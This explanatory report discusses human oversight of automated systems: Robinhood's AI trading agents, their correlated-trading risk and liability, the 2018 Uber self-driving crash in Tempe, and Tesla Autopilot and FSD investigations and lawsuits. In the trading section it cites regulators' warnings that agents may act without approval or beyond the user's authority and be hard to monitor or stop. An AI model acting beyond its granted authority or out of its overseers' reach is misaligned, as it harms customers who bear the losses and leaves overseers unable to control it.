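Even a slight similarity matters when there are many agents. Suppose that *N* agents each buy or sell *x* dollars of the same share on one day, and that each is equally likely to do either. If they decide independently, most purchases and sales cancel out, and the typical size of the imbalance (its standard deviation) is

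*x*√*N*.

For 150,000 agents trading $1,000 each, that is about $390,000. If the decisions of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical imbalance becomes

*x*√(*N*(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)).

With *ρ* = 0.01, the imbalance is about $15 million, nearly forty times as large. Nobody would notice so small a similarity by comparing two agents. If a tenth of Robinhood's customers had agents, the imbalance would be about $290 million.

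The example exaggerates the sums, because so many agents would hardly ever trade the same stock on the same day. An imbalance of $15 million would barely move the share price of a very large company, though it could move that of a small one. Human investors herd too, so agents make matters worse only if they trade more alike than the people they replace.

Customers cannot supervise this risk, because each of them sees only their own trade, which may be sensible, and not the other 149,999. A broker can see all its customers' orders and could slow them down or cap them. An exchange can see orders from many brokers.

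### The case for an agent

Robinhood's executives told Roberts that easy-to-use agents and libraries of financial data would give customers tools comparable to Wall Street's. The claim has some merit, because most people cannot write a trading program or read dozens of company reports, and a model can do both in minutes. Foster and Sherman, who are wary of the products, accept that AI may help investors find information, compare strategies and make better decisions.

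A standing instruction can also impose discipline. Another of Robinhood's examples is to keep 20% of a portfolio in one share and 80% in another. To do that, an agent must sell some of the share that has risen and buy more of the one that has fallen, which many people find hard to do in a crash.

The cost argument is weaker for small investors, whom wider access is meant to help. Robinhood's executives expect the cost of running the model to be negligible for most transactions, but most of the optional data services cost between $5 and $10 a month, and the most expensive costs $30. A $10 subscription costs $120 a year, which is 12% of a $1,000 account and 0.12% of a $100,000 one. Frequent trading adds to this. If an agent replaces everything in the account once a week and loses 0.05% on each purchase and each sale to the gap between buying and selling prices, the customer pays about 5% a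 year. An investor who buys and holds a low-cost index fund avoids nearly all of these costs. The number of accounts and tool uses does not show whether customers with agents have done better than such an investor, and Robinhood has an interest in trading activity, since its stated aim is to be the leading place for active traders.

Much of the discipline comes from having a rule, and software can follow a rule without a language model making decisions at the time of the trade. SoFi's Composer works roughly this way. AI can help the customer write a strategy, and the customer can test its rules on past prices before switching it on. The customer then examines one plan instead of approving a stream of orders. That seems a better use of limited attention, since users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected its plans much more often than its individual requests. A strategy that did well on past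 prices may still lose money, but the customer can at least know beforehand what it will do.

### Who answers for a bad trade

Robinhood's terms put the risk of agentic trading on the customer. The company discloses on its help pages that such trading may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", yet it makes the customer responsible for monitoring positions and "ensuring the agent is operating as intended". Customers are therefore responsible for a task that Robinhood warns they may be unable to do. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that customers choose the arrangement, keep any profits and can limit their exposure by depositing less.

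The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers customers' assets when a brokerage fails, but it does not compensate them for bad trades, according to Finder.

Robinhood also maintains that hosting agents is not financial advice. According to Roberts, the company likens an agent's suggestions and actions to something the customer got from the internet or a friend. The comparison fits an order to buy $200 of Ford, because the customer has made the decision, but it fits poorly when the customer asks for a portfolio of little-known companies and the agent picks them. Unlike the agent, a friend who gives a tip also does not normally place the order.

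Robinhood's position was also easier to defend when customers brought their own agents. *Put institutional power to work*, the web page for its in-app product, still states that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. Yet Robinhood selects the models offered for its in-app agents and builds the tools and the interface. In the testers' agreement, it called the agent a "first-party experience" powered by an outside company's model. Coinbase has accepted more responsibility. Its Advisor product is registered with the SEC as an investment adviser and has a duty to act in the customer's interest, although customers still take full responsibility for their own trading.

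Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats sent their letter, which contained 13 questions, to the SEC's chairman on 23 June 2026, before the in-app agents existed. They asked whether a broker keeps all its usual duties when a customer uses an outside agent, including the duty under Regulation Best Interest to put retail customers' interests first when recommending investments. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, what liability developers bear, and whether the SEC had required or recommended guardrails such as funding limits, order-size limits, approval procedures and transaction logs.

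The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. On 13 August, elmerdata.ai reported that it had found no public reply (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, has said more, though mainly about brokers' own use of agents. In *GenAI*, the generative AI section of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval or "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". It added that agents' multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace. In January 2026 Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, listed "trade execution agents" among the types that brokers were beginning to explore. He wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that these observations created no new legal requirements, but existing rules, such as those on supervision and record-keeping,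 still apply.

FINRA went further in its next annual report, published in December 2026. According to Almazora, the practices it suggested to brokers included keeping detailed activity logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and giving agents no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. Retail agents, however, exist to trade. Treating the two differently is partly reasonable, because a broker's own agent could reach thousands of customers' accounts, while a retail agent can trade in only one. But retail customers have to monitor their agents without the compliance departments that brokers have.

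## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe (2018)

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The person in charge of the car, Rafaela Vasquez, was trained and employed to supervise it, unlike retail investors, who supervise their trading agents in their spare time and without training.

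The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a US agency that investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign legal blame.

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own automated driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The system could do all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped. Because it was still in development, Uber put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Vasquez, the operator, therefore had to monitor the system, much like a driver using driver assistance.

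### The last 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 p.m. the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car, at that speed, was about 110 metres away from her. The table follows the NTSB's timeline, with rounded distances calculated from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
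|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 75 m | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 75 to 50 m | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 50 m | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
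| 1.5 | 30 m | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's path; system holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's path; system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

Uber's system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and changing her label did more harm than any single wrong label. The system used an object's earlier positions to predict its path only while the object's label stayed the same. Whenever Herzberg's label changed, the system treated her as a new object, ignored her earlier positions and relied on an assumption about how that kind of object moves. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, but Herzberg was walking across the road.

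Uber's engineers had also not programmed the system to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system made no sound when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to act on. Vasquez, who had already looked up, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

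Harder and earlier braking could have made a large difference even at that late stage. Police tests found that the car could brake at *a* = 9 metres per second squared on that road. Its speed 1.2 seconds before the impact was *v* = 19.3 metres per second, so its shortest stopping distance was

*v*²/2*a* ≈ 21 metres,

and it had about 22 metres left. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force. If they had taken a quarter of a second, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 17 mph. Uber's system could not have managed this even without the delay, because Uber had capped its braking at about three-quarters of what the car could do and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

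### What the operator was doing

Uber told its operators to watch the road and the system, to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to log unusual events on a tablet. It prohibited them from using mobile phones. An operator could take control at once by steering, braking or accelerating.

A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez looked. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash. In the three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times. According to the NTSB, she last looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The police estimated that she looked up half a second before it, as Sperling (2018) reported in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’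 on Hulu*.

Vasquez's personal phone was streaming *The Voice*, a television talent show, throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that this phone had distracted her. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, disputed this in *Demand For Dismissal* (2022). They wrote that the personal phone was on the passenger seat and that Vasquez was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed. They argued that the phone near her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow a constant stream of messages from headquarters. They added that one phone had a black case and the other a gold one, so anyone who watched the video carefully could tell them apart.

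This differs from what Vasquez told investigators in 2018. She said then that her work phone had been on the passenger seat and her personal phone in her purse, and that she had been looking at the tablet. The tablet's records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The streaming records show that the phone was playing a programme, but not that she was watching it. Prosecutors replied that she could present her version at trial, but the case never went to trial, so no jury decided which account was true.

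On either account she was not watching the road, and an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. Tempe's police chief said the day after the crash that it would have been difficult to avoid, and the car's own video shows Herzberg emerging from darkness about two seconds before the impact. But investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further than the video suggested.

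Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, objects on the website Visual Expert that the police reconstruction ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive. The objection is serious because an operator who sees a pedestrian must first judge whether the car will brake by itself, while an ordinary driver just brakes. Uber also expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. The 1.9 seconds had to include time for that judgement. However, Green's objection does not explain the five seconds in which Vasquez was looking down.

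### What made inattention likely

When Vasquez joined Uber in 2017, each test car carried two people. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes how the one in the driver's seat called out hazards and signs while the other confirmed on a laptop that the system had detected them. This gave both of them a reason to keep looking. That autumn Uber removed the second person and had the driver do the logging on the tablet. It told the NTSB that this let it put more cars on the road. Some employees heard that the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles, which Uber denied.

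The work became lonelier, and it was already repetitive. Vasquez had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Former employees told Wired that managers urged them to "crush miles". On the night of the crash, the car prompted Vasquez to take over only once in 39 minutes, for a few seconds. Vigilance declines in these conditions. Several operators said it was easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes.

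Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. This removed a safeguard that Uber's system did not fully replace. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car's own braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the car's manufacturer. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo either missed it or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

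Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera inside the car, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. She had received a bonus for her work in late 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

One of those dismissed, Adam Caplinger, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself. Managers then showed him a video of himself still typing after the car had started moving, which he did not remember doing. Uber relied partly on operators to report themselves and each other, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to notice.

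Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed company executives and lawyers to complain about poorly trained drivers and frequent damage to cars. He asked them to put a second operator back in every car and wrote that a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely.

After the crash, Uber put the second person back in its test cars and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and made the system keep an object's history when its label changed. By December 2018, when it resumed testing on public roads, Uber had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. In Uber's simulation, the revised software started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

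### Who answered for the death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the board attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The board also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

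Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB is inconsistent, because its analysis states that humans are very poor at monitoring automation, yet it names the human monitor as the cause and Uber only as a contributor. The board could answer that being poor at monitoring is different from spending a third of the trip looking down. But its ranking of the causes is a judgement about emphasis, and a reader could accept all its findings of fact and still reverse the order.

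Prosecutors assigned responsibility more narrowly. Those in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter that gave no reasons, Polk (2019), Yavapai's county attorney, stated that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Because Uber was no longer part of the case, the conflict no longer applied. The case returned to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Streetsblog USA (2020) asked whether Uber should be "off the hook".

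On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had left her alone in the car. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

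### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

There is a good case that Elish's term for someone who is blamed despite having little control applies here. Vasquez did not write the software, remove her colleague, choose the route or disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber gave her a task that people are known to do badly, then made it harder, and the system's only alert was useless. She was the only person prosecuted. If her lawyers were right about the phones, she was looking down because Uber required it.

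The argument for holding Vasquez responsible is that she had real control. She had a clear view of the road, a working brake and training for exactly this hazard, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island watched their instruments closely and were misled by them. The NTSB's evidence also indicates that she repeatedly chose to look elsewhere, while Mackworth's observers missed signals they were trying to watch for. Some of her fellow operators agreed. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photograph at work, told Wired that her conduct was far worse than his own.

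The term describes how the law divided the punishment better than it describes what Vasquez did that night. On the NTSB's account of her phone use, she was at fault, but this does not reduce Uber's fault, because 18 earlier cases had shown the company that operators would use their phones. In late 2017 Uber's cars were covering 84,000 miles a week, or about 2,900 hours of driving at the 29 mph average of Vasquez's last full loop. If operators had looked away for only 1% of that time, the cars would have driven unwatched for about 29 hours a week. Uber could not have removed that risk by dismissing the operators it caught, but the Volvo's own automatic braking would have reduced it whoever was in the seat.

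## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla sells two driver assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Their users do much the same job as Uber's operator in Tempe, but they are ordinary drivers with no training for it. By mid-2026 about 1.48 million people were paying for FSD, according to 力基咨询's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview of the American investigations into the system.

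### How the car checks that someone is watching

The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes Autopilot's two parts in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. The driver must keep watching the road while using either system and is responsible for any traffic offence that results.

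The products' names suggest that the driver has less to do. Tesla added "(Supervised)" after experts and regulators complained that "Full Self-Driving" was misleading, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). In December 2025 an administrative judge in California ruled that the original name was plainly untrue. Two months later the state dropped a planned 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences because the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there and had labelled Full Self-Driving as supervised.

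Tesla's older check on the driver uses a sensor to measure torque on the steering wheel, the slight turning force that a resting hand applies. If the sensor registers none for a while, the car displays a message, then sounds chimes and eventually shuts Autopilot off. This is a weak test of attention, because a person can hold the wheel while reading a phone. Newer cars also have a cabin camera that monitors the driver.

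By 2022, NHTSA had found evidence of this weakness. In 11 crashes, the car had detected hands on the wheel, but the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert until the final minute, and four gave none at all, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. NHTSA concluded that drivers were keeping their hands on the wheel, as Tesla requires, without necessarily paying attention (Fortune, 2022).

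### Crashes that an attentive driver had time to avoid

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. In the remaining 467, the Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road (145 crashes), the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering (111), or the car hit something in front of it (211). The frontal collisions killed 14 people.

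In 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), this was at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8. The hazard was therefore visible for five seconds or more in 59 of the 109 crashes (54%).

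Five seconds is enough time to stop even at motorway speed. A car travelling at speed *v* that can brake at *a* must start braking at least

*v*/2*a*

seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary object. At 70 mph (31 metres per second), and with the braking of 9 metres per second squared that police measured in Tempe, that is 1.7 seconds. A driver who could see the object for five seconds therefore had 3.3 seconds in which to notice it and react. With only two seconds' view, nobody could stop in time, but a driver who braked after one second would hit the object at about 46 mph, with less than half the energy.

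Investigators could establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them the driver did not brake, or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78% the driver steered equally late or not at all. In North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child.

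These figures cover only crashes, so they do not show how often Tesla drivers look away. If a driver notices a stopped fire engine and brakes, there is no crash to investigate. Even if drivers on Autopilot noticed 999 of every 1,000 such hazards, NHTSA's files would contain only the one they missed, and the drivers in those files would look very inattentive. For the same reason, crash records cannot be used to estimate how long a typical driver takes to resume control. They do show that when supervision failed, the driver usually had enough time to respond, and that Tesla's checks did not catch the lapse, since all the drivers had met its requirements for staying engaged.

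NHTSA put much of the blame on Autopilot's design. After comparing it with other manufacturers' systems, the agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would do a great deal of the driving. Autopilot also resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, then switched Autosteer off. The other systems the agency tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. Tesla's design discouraged drivers from staying involved, because they could lose Autosteer by making a small correction.

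### The recall of December 2023

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. The company accepted that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent the cars new software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering without realising it | An optional setting that cancels cruise control too, so that the car slows noticeably |
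| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop watching later in the journey | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on the cabin camera |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

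The suspension was the strongest of these measures. A warning comes only once a driver is distracted, but the prospect of a week without Autopilot gives drivers a reason to pay attention before then. The suspension still depends on the car detecting the inattention.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on the day it closed the original investigation. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, nine of them frontal collisions. That number alone proves little, since two million cars had received the recall and the agency did not yet have the mileage to calculate a crash rate. More worryingly, when its engineers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings, which suggests that a car with no working camera gained little from the recall.

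NHTSA also questioned whether the changes would last. Tesla had adjusted the closer monitoring after releasing it. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it back, even while driving. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) adds that Tesla had released other updates for related problems outside the recall, and the agency wanted to know why.

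By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit could match that rate. But the count includes every car that received the software, even if its owner never switched on the optional setting.

### When the car creates the hazard

In most of the frontal collisions, the hazard was already on the road and the driver had time to see it. FSD makes more of the driving decisions, so it can also create a hazard. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most of the reports involved a car driving through a red light or entering an oncoming lane.

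In some cases the car stopped at the red light and then drove on while it was still red. This is very hard to supervise, because a driver who feels the car stop can reasonably assume it will wait for green. A car that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared covers its first five metres in about 2.2 seconds. An alert driver with a foot near the brake can stop it in that time, but one who has relaxed at the light may not. Several incidents took place at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

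NHTSA is asking whether sudden manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". It noted that some cars appeared to change into an oncoming lane, giving drivers little notice or chance to intervene. In a December letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked for a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to include what the system detected and planned, any alerts, whether it had classed the driver as attentive, and whether it detected hands on the wheel. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The answers would let NHTSA determine whether drivers had failed to watch the road or had no time to react.

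By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the manufacturer and 4 media reports, and had added railway crossings to the investigation. In June 2025 a Tesla on FSD had driven onto railway tracks in Pennsylvania. The driver and passenger got out, and a freight train hit the car minutes later. 力基咨询 reports that the investigation was still at its first stage as of September 2026, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall by then.

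A separate investigation concerns fog, glare and dust, which can blind the cameras that FSD relies on. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. It had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Drivers can see fog and take over without waiting for an alert, but they cannot see the cameras' view, so they may not know when FSD has stopped working properly.

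### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee admitted fault, so the jury in Miami had to decide whether Tesla shared responsibility. Tesla argued that it did not, and that McGee had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

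快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that Tesla owes about $243 million in damages. About $43 million of this is compensation, a third of the roughly $130 million compensation total. The other $200 million (82%) is punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter and apply to Tesla alone.

In February 2026 a judge refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. They asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. If the court applied that limit to the $43 million in compensation Tesla was ordered to pay, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to $172 million. The attorneys general also argued that excessive punitive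 damages discourage useful innovation. The appeal was still pending in July.

The jury held both the person behind the wheel and the company responsible, which prosecutors in the Tempe case had not done. Two-thirds of the blame is a heavy share for McGee, but it seems fair for a driver who took his eyes off the road at 62 mph. Tesla's share is harder to assess. If McGee's foot was on the accelerator, Autopilot had less control than its critics assume. But NHTSA later found that Tesla's design encouraged drivers to trust the system more than it deserved, and a driver who trusts a system too much is more likely to reach for a phone.

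Few juries have considered this question, because Tesla usually settles. In September 2026 it settled, on confidential terms, a lawsuit over a Model S on Autopilot that hit a fire engine on a California motorway in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the judge had allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do.

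### Why "engaged at the time" does not show cause

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed through the brick wall of a house and killed Marta Avila, 76. The driver told police that the car was driving itself. Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, replied on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 mph and kept his foot there after the crash (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026).

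The NTSB's preliminary findings supported Tesla on the main point, that the driver had switched FSD on but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it hit the house, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Police had arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, and the pedal's position does not explain why he pressed it. He may have mistaken it for the brake. But the evidence so far gives no reason to blame the software for the speed.

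The Katy crash was also one of 46 special investigations that NHTSA had opened in a decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, by the Associated Press' count. Counting all 46 as crashes caused by the software would include Katy. The agency's review of 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use shows how misleading such a count can be. Investigators attributed 165 of them to another vehicle, and in 81 more Autopilot was not fully on or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. Together these make up about a quarter of the crashes reviewed.

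The word "engaged" can also include crashes in which Autopilot was no longer on. In its inquiry into the recall, NHTSA counted any crash in which Autopilot had been on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels more than 900 metres in that time, and its driver could have taken over well before the impact. The wide window is sensible for collecting reports, because a narrow one would miss crashes in which the system switched off at the last moment. Fortune reported that in the crashes with emergency vehicles that NHTSA examined in 2022, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the impact on average.

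A system that is off at the moment of impact may therefore still have contributed to the crash. NHTSA examined 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have accidentally cancelled Autosteer by moving the wheel while cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but no longer followed the lane. In 43 of these crashes, the impact came less than five seconds after Autosteer was cancelled. Tesla could truthfully report that Autosteer was off, but the design had helped to confuse drivers about whether the car was still steering.

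Several fatal crashes reported in 2026 are hard to interpret for these reasons. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed Stephen Field, 82. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's own data confirm driver assistance was on. If the driver was not pressing the accelerator, both the system and the person supervising it would have failed.

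A Tesla driver died in Mesa, Arizona, after another vehicle hit the back of their Model 3, which had stopped on a freeway with driver assistance on. A very similar death had occurred in Florida weeks earlier (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*). The system may have stopped the car for no good reason, or it may have responded to a fault, an obstacle or an unresponsive driver. The following driver may also have had time to avoid the car. Tesla redacted its explanations of both crashes from the public reports (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

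In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes from federal filings, which were again redacted. These cases deserve investigation, but nobody outside Tesla and the agency can tell from the word "engaged" what the software did. Tesla may have commercial reasons for the redactions, but they also prevent the public from ruling out the system as a cause in cases like Katy.

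Some crashes will happen with the system on even if it has no effect on safety. Suppose drivers use it for a share *m* of their miles and crash *k* times as often per mile when it is on. The share of all crashes that happen with it on is then

*mk*/(1 − *m* + *mk*).

If people drive 30% of their miles with the system on and it makes no difference to the risk of a crash, 30% of crashes will happen with it on. If it halves the risk, the share is about 18%, and if it doubles the risk, the share is 46%. A list of crashes with the system on isn't enough to tell which of these is true. Investigators also need to know how many miles people drove with the system on and off, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for those figures.

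### Tesla's safety figures

By May 2026 customers had driven more than 10 billion miles with FSD. Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles, which it presents as better than the average human driver. At that rate, 10 billion miles would include about 1,900 major collisions. Over so many miles, a system that often caused serious crashes despite its drivers is very unlikely to have produced such a low rate. The figure is much weaker evidence that FSD is safer than human drivers.

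Critics' first objection is that the crash rates being compared come from different mixes of roads. People use driver assistance disproportionately on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, while the average for human drivers includes city streets, night driving and bad weather. Suppose that every car, with or without the system, has one serious crash per 4 million miles on motorways and one per million elsewhere. If 90% of the system's miles are on motorways, it will average one crash per 3.1 million miles. Human drivers who do half their driving on motorways will average one per 1.6 million, so the system will appear nearly twice as safe even though it has no effect on crashes.

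The drivers and cars also differ. Tesla's customers own fairly new cars with modern brakes and airbags, while the national average includes old cars and teenage drivers. Comparing FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves would remove some of this difference, but the same owner may switch FSD on for an easy journey and off for a difficult one.

Tesla's published crash rates also depend on what it counts as a crash. NHTSA found that they have typically included only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Airbags go off in 18% of police-reported crashes, so comparing airbag crashes in Teslas with all police-reported crashes in other cars would make the Teslas look more than five times as safe as they are. Tesla can avoid that error by using the same definition for both groups, but its count may also be incomplete. A car can report a crash automatically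 only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna survives, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that had not reached Tesla this way. NHTSA has since opened a separate investigation into whether Tesla's crash reports to the agency are complete.

A fairer test would compare the same drivers, in the same cars and on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off. This would still measure the driver and the software together. If a driver brakes for a red light that FSD was about to run, the trip still counts toward FSD's crash-free miles. A low crash rate under supervision could come from excellent software, attentive drivers or both, so it cannot show how the car would perform with nobody watching.

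Drivers also cannot judge from their own experience whether it is safe to stop watching the road. At one major collision per 5.3 million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would average about 440 years between collisions. Almost every user will therefore have a car that has never had a serious crash, whether or not it is safe to stop watching. That record leads to automation complacency, which Tesla's warnings and suspensions have to counteract on every trip.

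## Driverless taxis and their remote staff

Tesla's customers have to watch the road while their cars drive, but a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel. The car does all the driving within a mapped area. When it encounters something it cannot interpret, it sends a question to an employee at a screen, who may be in another country. The industry calls this remote assistance.

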